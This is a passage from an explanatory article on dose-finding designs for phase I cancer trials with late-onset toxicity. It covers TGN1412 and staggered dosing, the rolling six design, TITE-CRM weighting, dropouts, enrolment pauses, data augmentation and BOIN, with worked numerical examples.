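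Liu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Let Y be 1 if a patient will have a DLT within the window and 0 if not, and let M be 1 if the result is still missing when the investigators choose the next dose. Then

Pr(M = 1 | Y = 0) > Pr(M = 1 | Y = 1).

A patient's result is missing until the patient has a DLT or reaches the end of the window, so results stay missing longer for patients who will finish safely than for those who will have a DLT. Statisticians call such missing data nonignorable, because whether a result is missing depends on what the result will be.

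A larger example shows the size of both errors. Suppose that 30% of patients at some dose will have a DLT, and that DLTs are spread evenly over the window. One hundred patients have finished the window, and another hundred are halfway through. (No dose-escalation trial is this large, but the big numbers remove the effect of chance.)

- Among those who have finished, 30 have had a DLT and 70 have not.
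- Among those halfway through, 15 have had a DLT and 85 are pending. Another 15 will have one later.
- Leaving out the pending patients gives 45 DLTs in 115 patients, or 39%.
- Counting them as safe gives 45 DLTs in 200 patients, or 22.5%.

If the target toxicity rate is 30%, the dose is exactly right. Investigators using the first shortcut would lower it, and those using the second would think they could raise it.

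Leaving out pending patients overestimates the risk of a DLT, counting them as safe underestimates it, and both errors grow with the number of patients pending. In a trial with a 26-week window and weekly arrivals, none of the first 25 patients has completed the window when the twenty-sixth arrives. Every known result is therefore a DLT, and if there has been even one, leaving out the pending patients puts the risk at 100%. The 25 patients have been in the trial for 13 weeks on average, half the window. If they all took a dose with a true risk of 30%, and DLTs were spread evenly over the window, counting the pending patients as safe would put the risk at about 15%.

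The first shortcut is an easy mistake to make with the CRM, because its curve can be refitted to whatever results are available. Liu and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't require investigators to wait for the rest. This shortcut makes escalation overly cautious, which leaves more patients on doses too low to treat their cancer. The second shortcut is more dangerous for later patients, because it can raise the dose while toxicity is still developing in earlier ones.

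Inevaluable patients can cause the first error even in a trial that waits. Frankel and colleagues found that as more patients became inevaluable, the MTD chosen in their simulated trials tended to be lower. Patients who drop out are counted only if they had a DLT first. If the window were extremely long, every patient would either have a DLT or drop out, so only patients with DLTs would be counted and every dose would look toxic. Lengthening the window to catch late toxicity therefore adds some of this bias, unless the investigators also use the time that the dropouts spent in the trial.

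Investigators can avoid both errors by giving a pending patient partial weight, as TITE-CRM does, or by restricting what they do until the missing results can no longer change the decision.

### Staggered dosing and the TGN1412 trial

Some reactions are so fast that even a cohort of three is too many to dose at once. In staggered dosing, investigators treat one person first, often called the sentinel, and wait a set time before treating the rest. They may also wait between the remaining people, or between cohorts.

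The best-known argument for doing this comes from the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, in London on 13 March 2006. Six healthy young men received the antibody and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that the infusions were ten minutes apart. Five of the six men developed a severe headache, a median of 60 minutes after their infusion. All six were critically ill within 12 to 16 hours, with lung damage and failing kidneys. They all survived, although two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days.

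The last of the six men received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The investigators had treated all or nearly all of the others before the first man's headache could have served as a warning. Waiting two hours after dosing the first man would have been enough to see the first symptoms, and waiting a day would have shown how serious they were.

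An immunologist's response to the ethics committee, written on the sponsor's headed paper, had discussed the danger of a massive release of inflammatory signals by the immune system and rated the risk as low. Neither the medical assessor at the UK medicines regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the interval between volunteers. The information sheet told the men that the investigators would stagger the dosing "for practical reasons" rather than to watch for a reaction.

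Blood tests could not have provided the warning either. Suntharalingam and colleagues note that an outside laboratory analysed the samples eight hours after infusion, as the protocol specified, so the doctors did not have the results while the reactions were developing. The gap between participants has to cover both the time until a reaction occurs and the time needed to detect it. The Royal Statistical Society therefore recommended that protocols for first-in-human trials justify a "proper interval" between participants and state how long safety-related laboratory results will take.

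CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports a similar recommendation from an official expert group led by Gordon Duff: investigators testing novel, potentially high-risk drugs should give the first dose to only one person, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop. In 2007, the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials that advises dosing one participant first and observing them before dosing others, for a period that depends on the drug. The agency revised the guideline in 2017, partly because a volunteer had died in the French trial of BIA 10-2474 the year before, and extended it to other early trials, including those with repeated doses.

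A gap of hours or days between patients can catch allergic reactions, infusion reactions and immune reactions like the one to TGN1412, but it is of little use against anything slower. The first patients to take fialuridine had only mild side effects for eight weeks, so a gap of a day or even a week between them would have made no difference. If DLTs are spread evenly over a 28-day window, a sentinel who is well after 24 hours has passed less than 4% of the risk. The investigators can start the second patient with some confidence that the drug does not cause an immediate catastrophe, but the first patient's outcome is still pending.

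One sentinel can also miss a fast reaction that affects only some people. If a drug causes an immediate reaction in one person in five, there is an 80% chance that the sentinel will not have it. TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so any treated sentinel would have revealed the problem. But the sentinel has to receive the drug for the gap to be informative, and two of the eight volunteers were given a placebo. A first participant chosen at random would have had a one-in-four chance of being one of them.

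### The rolling six design

Skolnik and colleagues proposed the rolling six design, another way to reduce waiting, in *Shortening the timeline of pediatric phase I trials* (2008). It lets up to six patients start the same dose while earlier results are pending. Investigators need no statistical model. They count the patients at the current dose, the DLTs and the pending results, then look up what to do with the next patient. The table condenses the version that Frankel and colleagues set out.

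| Patients started at this dose | DLTs so far | Results pending | Next patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | Any number | Same dose |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | None | Higher dose |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 1 or more | Same dose |
| 1 to 5 | 1 | Any number | Same dose |
| 6 | 0 | None or 1 | Higher dose |
| 6 | 0 | 2 or more | Wait |
| 6 | 1 | None | Higher dose |
| 6 | 1 | 1 or more | Wait |
| 2 to 6 | 2 or more | Any number | Lower dose |

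The dose goes up only when no pending result could change the decision. If five of six patients have finished without a DLT, there can be at most one DLT in six, which still permits escalation. If only four have finished, the other two could both have DLTs, so the next patient has to wait.

The rolling six can take longer than the 3+3 to raise the dose when nobody has a DLT. Suppose that patients arrive weekly and the window is 28 days. Under the rolling six, six patients start on days 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. The first three have finished by day 42, but the other three results are still pending, so the patient who arrives that day can't enroll. Neither can the patient who arrives on day 49, when two results are pending. The dose can go up on day 56, when the fifth patient finishes. Under the 3+3, only three patients would have started, and the dose would have gone up on day 42, two weeks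 earlier.

The result is different if the second patient has a DLT on day 17. In the rolling six, the same six patients start on the same days and the last one finishes on day 63. The investigators then raise the dose, because only one of the six had a DLT. In the 3+3, the investigators wait until day 42 for the first three results. They then treat three more patients, who start on days 42, 49 and 56, and cannot raise the dose until day 84. The rolling six saves three weeks because the extra patients have already started when the investigators need them.

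The rolling six also loses less time than the 3+3 when a patient drops out. If no patient has a dose-limiting toxicity but the third can no longer be evaluated from day 30, the 3+3 loses three weeks and the rolling six loses one.

The design saves some time, but less than its inventors hoped. In simulations by Frankel and colleagues, a typical trial took 16.4 months on average with this design and 19.5 with the 3+3. They attribute the shortfall to the rule that keeps the dose from rising after three good results if any later patient is still pending. They suggest allowing the rise as long as none of the pending patients has had a DLT so far, which cut the simulated average to 13.0 months. The change is less conservative, as they concede. It is the third option, raising the dose on incomplete results, because up to five patients at the lower dose could still have a DLT after someone has started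 the higher one.

The original rolling six design also has a safety drawback. If patients arrive quickly, all six can be taking an untested dose before the first has finished the observation window, compared with three in a 3+3. *The menin inhibitor revumenib in KMT2A-rearranged or NPM1-mutant leukaemia*, the report of a recent trial with 28-day cycles, repeats the usual claim that the rolling six shortens phase I without increasing the risk of toxicity. This is true of each patient's risk at a given dose, but the design may harm more patients if the dose turns out to be too high.

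This drawback is easier to accept in children's trials, because investigators have usually tested the drug in adults first and have a fair idea of the tolerable dose. The Children's Oncology Group, a large research network, adopted the rolling six as its standard phase I design. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Superiority of the Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* that the group's trials run at many hospitals and recruit quickly, so pauses in enrolment were a particular nuisance.

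The 5-fluorouracil trial that Yin and colleagues re-analysed used the rolling six in children and young adults with recurrent ependymoma, a tumour of the brain or spinal cord. Patients received the drug weekly for four weeks and then rested for two, and this six-week cycle was also the observation window. The starting dose was 500 mg per square metre of body surface (Wright, Daryani and colleagues, 2015, *Phase I study of 5-fluorouracil in children and young adults*). Two of the five patients who received 650 mg had a grade 4 shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, as did three of the 15 who received 500 mg at some stage of the trial. Because of toxicity, the investigators lowered the dose, eventually to 400 mg.

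An interim analysis then showed that blood toxicity was associated with the number of chemotherapy regimens a patient had already had. The investigators amended the protocol to raise the dose again in patients with less previous treatment, using the 3+3 design for this second escalation. They enrolled 26 patients in total, 23 of them evaluable.

The rolling six could avoid some long suspensions of enrolment, but it did not lengthen the six-week observation window. Patients could continue treatment for up to 16 cycles, or 96 weeks, but only toxicity in the first six weeks counted towards dose decisions. Investigators typically limit the window to the first cycle when they use this design. Yin and colleagues found 76 published rolling six trials, and only five had a longer window.

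## How does TITE-CRM use patients who have not finished the window?

The rolling six handles pending patients by limiting how many can start a dose and when the dose can rise. TITE-CRM instead uses the follow-up that pending patients have already completed. A patient who is halfway through the window without toxicity counts as evidence that the dose is tolerable, but weaker evidence than a patient who has finished the window without toxicity.

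Cheung and Chappell (2000) introduced TITE-CRM in *Sequential Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials with Late-Onset Toxicities*. They designed it for treatments such as radiation, whose effects can appear so late that waiting for each patient to finish the observation window would make a trial impractically long. In their simulations, a trial that could take up to 12 years with the ordinary CRM took two to four years with TITE-CRM, with comparable accuracy and safety.

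### From pending patients to the next dose

TITE-CRM uses the same starting guesses as the ordinary CRM and joins them with the same curve, which has an adjustable number, β. Let F(d) be the probability on this curve that a patient at dose d has a DLT within the full window. With the simplest curve, F(d) is the original guess for dose d raised to the power exp(β).

The investigators also need a prior, which states how far β might plausibly be from zero before there are any results. The manual page *Executing the TITE-CRM*, for the software package dfcrm, gives the default as a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 1.34. This prior is vague enough that a few patients' results can move the estimate a long way. For a dose with a guess of 25%, values of β within one standard deviation of zero correspond to toxicity probabilities from about 1% to 65%.

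Next comes the likelihood, which is the probability of everything the investigators have observed so far, calculated for each possible value of β. Each patient contributes one factor to it:

- A patient who has had a DLT contributes F(d).
- A patient who has finished the window without a DLT contributes 1 − F(d).
- A pending patient contributes 1 − wF(d), where w is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the window.

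The weight has a definite meaning. A pending patient would have had a DLT by now only if two things were true. The patient would have to be one of those who get a DLT within the window, which has probability F(d), and the DLT would have to come early enough to have appeared already, which has probability w. The chance of a DLT so far is therefore wF(d), and the chance of none so far is 1 − wF(d). In other words, w is the chance that a toxicity due within the window would have shown by now. If U is the time to a DLT, u the patient's follow-up and T the length of the window, then

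w = Pr(U ≤ u | U ≤ T).

On the first day w is 0, so the patient contributes a factor of 1, which has no effect on the estimate. On the last day w is 1 and the factor is 1 − F(d), the same as for any patient who finishes the window without toxicity. If F(d) is 25%, the factor falls from 1 to 0.875 when w is one half and to 0.75 when w is 1.

The full likelihood is the product of these factors. Van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020) write it as follows in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, where y is 1 for a patient who has had a DLT and 0 for anyone else:

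L(β) = ∏ [wF(d)]^y × [1 − wF(d)]^(1 − y).

TITE-CRM sets a patient's weight, w, to 1 as soon as they have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). *Escalation with Overdose Control Using Time to Toxicity* notes that a DLT in the first week therefore has the same effect on the estimated risk as one in the last week. Time enters the calculation only through the weights of patients who haven't had a DLT.

To choose the next dose, the investigators multiply the likelihood by the prior, calculate the average value of β under the resulting distribution, and put that average into the curve. This gives an estimated probability of a DLT at each dose. The next patient gets the dose whose estimate is closest to the target or, in some trials, the highest dose whose estimate is below it. The investigators repeat the calculation whenever a patient arrives.

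Once the last patient has finished the window, every weight is 1 and the calculation is the same as in the ordinary CRM. Badly chosen weights therefore do most of their harm during the trial, by putting patients on the wrong doses. They have less effect on the final estimate, unless many patients drop out.

The weighting corrects the errors from both shortcuts. In the previous section's example, the true risk was 30% and half of the 200 patients were halfway through the window. The shortcuts gave estimates of 39% and 22.5%. With a weight of 0.5 for each pending patient, the likelihood is highest at exactly 30%.

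### Six patients at one dose

Real decisions are based on far fewer patients. Suppose six patients have taken the same dose in a trial with a 12-week window and a target DLT rate of 25%. One has had a DLT, two have finished the window without one, and three have had none so far after 3, 6 and 9 weeks.

The commonest choice of weights is uniform, w = u/T, so the pending patients get 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If p is the probability of a DLT at this dose, the likelihood is

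p × (1 − p)² × (1 − 0.25p) × (1 − 0.5p) × (1 − 0.75p).

If we leave out the prior and the other doses for now, the likelihood is highest when p is about 23%. A quick approximation gives nearly the same answer. The three weights add up to 1.5, so the investigators have roughly one DLT in 4.5 patients, or 22%.

Uniform weights are right only if DLTs are spread evenly over the window. If DLTs tend to come late, a patient who is well at 3 weeks has passed very little of the risk. The weight w = (u/T)² describes one such pattern, in which only a quarter of DLTs come in the first half of the window and 44% come in the last three weeks. If DLTs tend to come early, w = √(u/T) would be more suitable, as it assumes that half of them come in the first three weeks.

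| How the investigators treat the three pending patients | Weights at 3, 6 and 9 weeks | Estimated probability of a DLT |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | None | 33% |
| Assume that DLTs come late, w = (u/T)² | 0.06, 0.25, 0.56 | 27% |
| Assume that DLTs are spread evenly, w = u/T | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 23% |
| Assume that DLTs come early, w = √(u/T) | 0.5, 0.71, 0.87 | 20% |
| Count them as safe | 1, 1, 1 | 17% |

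Every row uses the same patients and results, but changing the assumed timing from even to late moves the estimate from below the target to above it.

The difference of four percentage points is small compared with random variation. Even if all three pending patients finished the window without a DLT, one DLT in six patients would be compatible with a true risk from under 1% to about 64%. But the investigators still have to choose a dose for the next patient, and under this method that choice depends on the estimate alone.

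The estimate also changes quickly as the trial goes on. If three more weeks pass without a DLT, it falls from 23% to about 19% with uniform weights. If instead the patient who was at 9 weeks has a DLT a week later, it rises to about 43%.

Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest a way to decide whether to wait. The investigators calculate the dose twice, once assuming that every pending patient will have a DLT and once assuming that none will. If the dose is the same both times, they gain nothing by pausing. Here the two extremes are four DLTs in six patients (67%) and one in six (17%), so the pending results could change the dose.

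The calculation also depends on up-to-date records. If a hospital is slow to report a DLT, the statistician will treat that patient as still under observation with no DLT, and the patient's weight will grow every day. In the example, the single-dose estimate would be zero if the only DLT had not been reported. Van Werkhoven and colleagues found that staff sometimes took a long time to enter data. The Netherlands Cancer Institute therefore keeps a small separate database with only the information needed to calculate the next dose.

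### Choosing the weights

Investigators have to choose the weights before they know when toxicity will appear. In the review by Yin and colleagues, 33 of 61 published TITE-CRM trials (54%) used uniform weights, nine used something else, and the other 19 apparently did not report their choice.

The uniform weight w = u/T is exactly the right probability when DLTs are spread evenly over the window. It is also a good approximation if the risk per week stays constant among patients who are still well. With a 25% total risk, the correct weight halfway through the window would be 0.54 instead of 0.5. Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026) therefore overstate the problem when they argue in *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* that uniform weights are ad hoc and have "no probabilistic justification".

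Their practical objection is stronger. A patient with 4 weeks of follow-up in a 12-week window gets a weight of one third whether DLTs usually come in weeks 1 to 3 or weeks 8 to 12. When toxicity comes late, that weight is too high, and the investigators may raise the dose too soon.

In the example of the 200 patients, suppose that only a quarter of DLTs come in the first half of the window, but the investigators use uniform weights. The hundred patients who are halfway through will have had seven or eight DLTs instead of 15, and the estimate will be about 25.5% when the true risk is 30%. Counting the pending patients as safe would have given about 19%. Even the wrong weights therefore remove more than half of the error, but the estimate still understates the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error, and a larger trial would not reduce it as long as half of the patients were still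 pending.

Hawila and Wages (2025), in *Shift Models for Dose-Finding in Ordered Groups with Late-Onset Toxicity*, repeat the usual defence that uniform weights perform well in most scenarios. However, they simulated only DLTs that were spread evenly or concentrated early, so they did not test what happens when toxicity comes late. Uniform weights match the even pattern perfectly and err on the side of caution when DLTs come early.

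Investigators who know something about when toxicities tend to appear can set the weights accordingly. One lung cancer trial, which combined olaparib with chemotherapy and radiation, had a one-year window. Van Werkhoven and colleagues explain that blood toxicities usually come early and lung inflammation later, and that the investigators expected the two to be about equally common. The investigators therefore let the weight rise to 0.5 over the first three months and to 1 over the other nine. If the weight had risen evenly over the year, it would have been only 0.25 at three months.

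*Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial whose weights rise even more steeply. Its window runs for 52 weeks after radiotherapy combined with an experimental drug, AZD6738. A patient gets a weight of 60% at 8 weeks and 80% at 12 weeks, compared with 15% and 23% under uniform weights. By the definition of w, the 80% weight is correct only if four out of five DLTs due within the year appear in the first 12 weeks. If DLTs are spread evenly over the year, patients at 12 weeks get more than three times the weight they should.

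Another option is to adjust the weights during the trial. Cheung and Chappell proposed adaptive weights in 2000, and dfcrm includes them. According to *TITELogisticLogNormal*, a manual page for other dose-finding software, adaptive weights are higher than uniform ones when the DLTs so far have come early, and lower when they have come late. In *Time-to-event continual reassessment method incorporating treatment cycle information*, Huang and Kuan later proposed updating the weights with data from each treatment cycle.

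There are few DLTs to adapt the weights to. A trial of 30 patients with a 25% risk of DLT would have seven or eight by the end, and perhaps one or two when the investigators make the early decisions. A few weeks into a 12-week window, every DLT so far must also have been an early one, so weights based only on the timing of those DLTs could be too high while most of the follow-up is still to come.

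The choice of weights is usually impossible to check afterwards. Yin and colleagues found that 35 of the 61 trials did not report when their DLTs occurred, and most of the others had too few DLTs to test the assumption behind the weights.

### Sharing information across doses

The single-dose example left out the other doses. In the full method, every patient's result changes β, which changes the estimate at every dose.

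Suppose the same six patients took the third of five doses, and the investigators had guessed that the five had DLT probabilities of 5, 12, 25, 40 and 55%. With dfcrm's default prior and the simplest curve, the model gives the following estimates.

| Dose | Original guess | Estimate with uniform weights | Estimate if DLTs come late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| 3 | 25% | 27% | 30% |
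| 4 | 40% | 42% | 45% |
| 5 | 55% | 57% | 60% |

The estimates have moved even for the four doses that nobody has taken. The estimates for the third dose are a few points higher than the 23% and 27% calculated earlier, because the full method averages over all plausible values of β. Curves with much higher toxicity remain plausible after one DLT among so few patients, and they raise the average.

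With a target of 25%, the next patient gets the third dose under either set of weights. The assumed timing changes the dose only when two doses are almost equally close to the target. With a target of 22%, for example, uniform weights would keep the trial at the third dose, and the late weights would move it down to the second.

Sharing information can also send patients to a dose that nobody has tried. Brock (2023) gives an example in *Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, using the same five guesses, a target of 25% and a window of 126 days. Four patients on the third dose are 73, 66, 35 and 28 days into the window, and none has had a DLT. The estimates for the top three doses are 19, 28 and 38%, so the method recommends the fourth dose for the next patient.

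The four weights add up to 1.6, which is less follow-up than two patients who had finished the window would provide, and no patient is 60% of the way through it. Brock advises treating the result with caution because no patient has yet received the fourth dose. If toxicity on this treatment usually began in the fourth month, all four patients could still have a DLT.

For this reason, investigators rarely use the model without restrictions from the start. Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022) describe the original safeguard in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities*: until the first DLT, the dose rises one level at a time, and each patient completes the full window before the next one gets a dose. This is safe but slow. In their own version, Barnett and colleagues required only one cycle of follow-up.

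Most trials also forbid skipping a dose and set a minimum amount of follow-up before the dose can rise. In the olaparib trial, at least three patients had to take a dose for three months each before it could be raised. CHARIOT, a British trial in oesophageal cancer with a 24-week window, follows its first three patients for the full window before any escalation. These safeguards matter most when patients arrive quickly. Polley warned in *Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* that TITE-CRM can then raise the dose too aggressively if toxicity is late.

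### Patients who leave early

A pending patient's weight normally reaches 1. If the patient leaves the trial at week 5 of 12, the weight stays at its week-5 value. TITE-CRM can therefore use the time that dropouts spent in the trial, which designs based on yes-or-no outcomes discard.

Biard, Cheng and colleagues tested how well this works in *A simulation study of approaches for handling disease progression*, basing their simulations on a sarcoma trial with an eight-week window. Under standard treatment, the cancer would have progressed within six weeks in half of such patients, so the investigators expected to lose many of them before the window closed.

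In one scenario, the second of five doses was the true MTD and each simulated trial enrolled 24 patients. With no dropouts, TITE-CRM chose the right dose in 62.7% of trials and too high a dose in 25.0%. Biard and colleagues also simulated trials in which each patient had a 60% chance of progressing, and so dropping out, within the window. When they kept all the dropouts and replaced none, TITE-CRM chose the right dose in 53.4% of trials and too high a dose in 33.9%. Each dropout took up one of the 24 places but provided only part of an observation.

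Partial weights let TITE-CRM use data from patients who drop out, but they do not make up for the missing follow-up. Replacing patients who left in the first four weeks, while still using their partial follow-up, raised the share of correct dose choices to 57.3% but required six or seven extra patients per trial. The chosen dose was still too high in 31.6% of trials.

These simulations also assumed that progression and toxicity were unrelated. In a real trial, a patient who leaves because their cancer is progressing may be more likely to have a DLT than one who stays. If so, treating the dropout as an ordinary patient with less follow-up would make the dose look safer than it is.

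Time in the trial is also a poor measure of exposure if a patient stops taking the drug. In the olaparib trial, if a patient had no DLT but took less than 80% of the planned dose, their weight was based on follow-up only to the last day of full treatment. A patient who took the drug for two months and then stopped would therefore get no additional weight for the time after stopping.

### The pancreatic cancer trial

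The pancreatic cancer trial from the previous section used TITE-CRM to choose the dose of cisplatin, which was given with fixed doses of gemcitabine and radiation. The investigators started cisplatin at 30 mg per square metre of body surface and hoped to reach 50 mg. The observation window was nine weeks and the target toxicity rate was 20%. The trial ran for 75.4 weeks, from 17 April 2000 to 27 September 2001. Yin and colleagues estimated that waiting for complete follow-up would have taken 162 weeks.

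None of the patients who took 30 or 40 mg had a DLT, but four of the eight who took 50 mg did. The MTD was 40 mg, with an estimated DLT probability of 20%. Only five patients had taken that dose, and the estimate would have been zero based on their results alone. The 20% came mostly from the patients on 50 mg, whose DLTs raised the estimate for 40 mg because the model fits a single dose-toxicity curve to all the doses.

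This was probably a sensible correction, since five patients without a DLT are weak evidence of safety when half of those on the next dose had one. But the method put more patients on too high a dose than a typical phase I trial would, as the investigators acknowledged. Eight of the 19 patients took a dose above the MTD, whereas a 3+3 trial would have treated at most six at that level before stopping.

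As a safeguard, the protocol required at least two patients to complete nine weeks at one dose level before the next patient could receive a higher one. Yin and colleagues reconstructed the trial patient by patient and found that the investigators had not followed this rule. Only the first patient had finished the window when the fifth enrolled, so the fifth should have received the starting dose. The investigators gave that patient the second dose level instead and did not explain why in their paper.

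Yin and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have counted total follow-up, and allowed escalation once the patients had accumulated 18 weeks between them, the equivalent of two complete patients. That would be a much weaker rule if toxicity came late. For example, one finished patient and three patients at 3 weeks have 18 weeks of follow-up. With uniform weights they count as two complete patients, but with w = (u/T)² they count as only 1.3. The three unfinished patients would not have reached the last six weeks of the window, when most of the DLTs would occur.

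The fifth patient had no DLT at the second level, 40 mg, so the early escalation apparently did no harm. It is hard to say how often this happens in other trials. Of the 61 TITE-CRM trials that Yin and colleagues reviewed, only five reported enough to repeat the final analysis, and this was the only one that reported enough to check the decisions made during the trial. Those decisions could be checked in 58 of the 76 rolling six trials, because rolling six rules need only counts of patients and DLTs.

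### Toxicity after the window

TITE-CRM makes longer windows practical. The median window in the trials that Yin and colleagues reviewed was 12 weeks, and the longest was 104 weeks. But the method provides no information about harm after the window closes at time T. The weight w describes only the timing of toxicities that occur by T, and F(d) is the probability of having one by then.

A patient who finishes a 12-week window without a DLT contributes a factor of 1 − F(d) to the likelihood. If that patient has a severe reaction in week 13, the factor stays the same, and the model still counts the patient as having had no DLT. Yin and colleagues found no TITE-CRM trial that planned to redefine its DLT outcomes if late toxicities appeared. Investigators can still respond to the reaction by overruling the model, and van Werkhoven and colleagues advise them never to follow its recommendation blindly.

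With a 28-day window, TITE-CRM also would not have detected the danger in the fialuridine trial, because every patient's data would have reached a weight of 1 by day 28, weeks before the serious side effects began.

Entering a larger T into the formula does not solve the problem. Suppose the investigators in the six-patient example change the window from 12 weeks to 24 without following anyone for longer. The two patients who had finished are now pending, with weights of 0.5, and the other three weights are halved. The single-dose estimate doubles from 23% to 46%. The increase comes entirely from the uniform weights, which assume that DLTs will be as common in weeks 13 to 24 as in the first 12. If no DLTs occur after week 12, the true risk over 24 weeks is the same as the risk over 12 weeks. If toxicity builds up with continued treatment, the true risk could be higher than 46%. The investigators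 can only find out how common later DLTs are by following patients past week 12.

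## Which designs protect patients best when toxicity comes late?

TITE-CRM counts partial follow-up as partial evidence of safety, which can mislead investigators when patients arrive quickly and toxicity comes late. Ten patients who have each completed a tenth of the window count as much as one who has completed all of it, although none of the ten may have reached the weeks in which the drug causes harm. Most proposed remedies make the trial wait in some circumstances, and they differ mainly in what triggers the wait.

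### How brief follow-up adds up

In Brock's example, a total weight of 1.6 from four patients without a DLT was enough for TITE-CRM to recommend an untried dose. The table shows how soon patients on one dose reach at least that total in a trial with a 12-week window, uniform weights and no DLTs so far. The last column is for a dose that is far too toxic, where half of the patients will have a DLT but only a quarter of those DLTs come in the first six weeks.

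| Arrivals | Patients on the dose by then | Longest follow-up | Chance that nobody has had a DLT yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 4 weeks | 3 | 12 weeks | 37% |
| One a week | 6 | 6 weeks | 72% |
| Three a week | 11 | Under 4 weeks | 82% |

Faster accrual exposes more patients and makes a warning less likely. With three arrivals a week, eleven patients are already taking the dose when the twelfth arrives, and five or six of those eleven will have a DLT. But there is an 82% chance that none of them has had one yet, in which case TITE-CRM may recommend a higher dose for the twelfth patient.

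In Polley's simulations, which were based on a neuro-oncology trial, TITE-CRM exposed a considerable number of patients to toxic doses. Polley tested two remedies, a modification that TITE-CRM's creator had proposed and a rule that suspends accrual. Both made the simulated trials much safer while still choosing the MTD with good accuracy. Suspending accrual helps because investigators can keep following the patients already in the trial without exposing new ones.

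The team running CHARIOT, the oesophageal cancer trial with a 24-week window, controlled the speed of recruitment directly. Holmes (2018) described a plan to recruit up to 25 patients through a limited number of slots, with the team accepting different rates at different stages. The plan set no minimum follow-up before escalation but forbade skipping untried treatment schedules. Two years later, van Werkhoven and colleagues described a stricter design, which required full follow-up of the first three patients before any escalation. Slots are easy to run, but Holmes presented the decision of when to close them as an unsolved problem.

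### Pausing when the predicted risk is too high

The predictive-probability method turns this decision into a rule. Whenever a patient is ready to enrol, the investigators use all the follow-up so far to calculate the probability that the doses they might give carry an unacceptable risk. If that probability exceeds a limit set in the protocol, they suspend enrolment. They resume it if further follow-up brings the probability back below the limit, and they may suspend and resume it several times.

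Ordinary TITE-CRM chooses the dose from a single best estimate of the risk, whereas this rule also accounts for how uncertain the estimate is. For the eleven patients in the last row of the table, the best estimate of the risk from their results alone is zero, and it would also be zero if all eleven had finished the window. But if the investigators considered every risk from 0 to 100% equally likely before the trial, the probability that the true risk exceeds 40% would be about 0.2% had all eleven finished without a DLT. With less than four weeks of follow-up each, and uniform weights, it is about 36%.

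If the protocol allowed no more than a 20% probability of such a high risk, the investigators would now pause enrollment. If no DLTs occurred in the meantime, the probability would fall to about 26% after one week and 17% after two, so enrollment would resume during the second week.

How well the pause protects patients depends on the assumed timing of DLTs. When the trial reopens, the first patient is less than halfway through the window. If only a quarter of DLTs occur in the first half, the probability that the DLT risk exceeds 40% is about 43% at that point, more than twice the limit, so the investigators should still be waiting.

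A fixed cap on enrolment avoids that assumption. The time-to-toxicity version of *Escalation with Overdose Control* chooses doses to limit the chance of overdose, but it too needs a model. The protocol in *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy*, for a pancreatic cancer trial, combines a probability rule with a cap. The investigators expect complications in 25% of patients within 90 days. They suspend enrolment if there is at least a 70% probability that the true rate exceeds 40%, as there would be after complications in two of the first three patients. They also pause after six patients if enrolment is fast, so that safety results can accumulate.

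### Filling in the missing outcomes

Liu and colleagues, who proved that leaving out pending patients exaggerates the risk, proposed the data-augmentation CRM. It treats pending outcomes as missing data and fills them in repeatedly with plausible values. A computer program carries out the following steps:

1. It starts with provisional values for the toxicity curve and for the timing of DLTs.
2. It calculates each pending patient's chance of still having a DLT within the window.
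3. It draws a yes or a no for each of these patients at random, according to that chance.
4. It estimates the curve and the timing again from the completed data, and returns to step 2.

After many rounds, the program averages the estimates, and the investigators choose the next dose as in the ordinary CRM. Because of the random draws, the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about the missing outcomes.

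With p for the probability of a DLT at the patient's dose and w for the TITE-CRM weight, a pending patient's chance of still having a DLT is

p(1 − w) / (1 − wp).

The numerator is the probability of having a DLT later in the window, and the denominator is the probability of having had none so far. In the previous section's six-patient example, one patient had a DLT and three were pending at 3, 6 and 9 weeks of a 12-week window. If DLTs are spread evenly over the window and p is 23%, the three pending patients have chances of about 18, 13 and 7% of a later DLT, or 0.38 expected DLTs in total. Adding the one that has already occurred gives 1.38 DLTs in six patients, or 23%.

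TITE-CRM's likelihood gave the same estimate with uniform weights. If DLTs come late, with only a quarter in the first half of the window, the chances become 26, 22 and 14% and the estimate is 27%, which again matches TITE-CRM with the corresponding weights. Filling in the outcomes therefore gives no more safety information from the same patients if the assumed timing is the same.

Data augmentation has the potential advantage of using DLTs observed during the trial to estimate when they tend to occur. Early on there are few or no DLTs, so, as with adaptive weights, the estimated timing depends mostly on what the investigators assumed beforehand. Filling in missing outcomes also doesn't limit how many people start an untested dose, so investigators may still need to pause enrollment.

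### TITE-BOIN and rules fixed in advance

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) lets investigators choose each dose from a table prepared before the trial, without running a model at every decision. The choice depends on the proportion of patients at the current dose who have had a DLT. For a target DLT rate of 20%, the usual settings raise the dose if this proportion is at most 15.7%, lower it if the proportion is above 23.8%, and otherwise give the next cohort the same dose. The FDA recognised BOIN as fit for dose finding in 2021.

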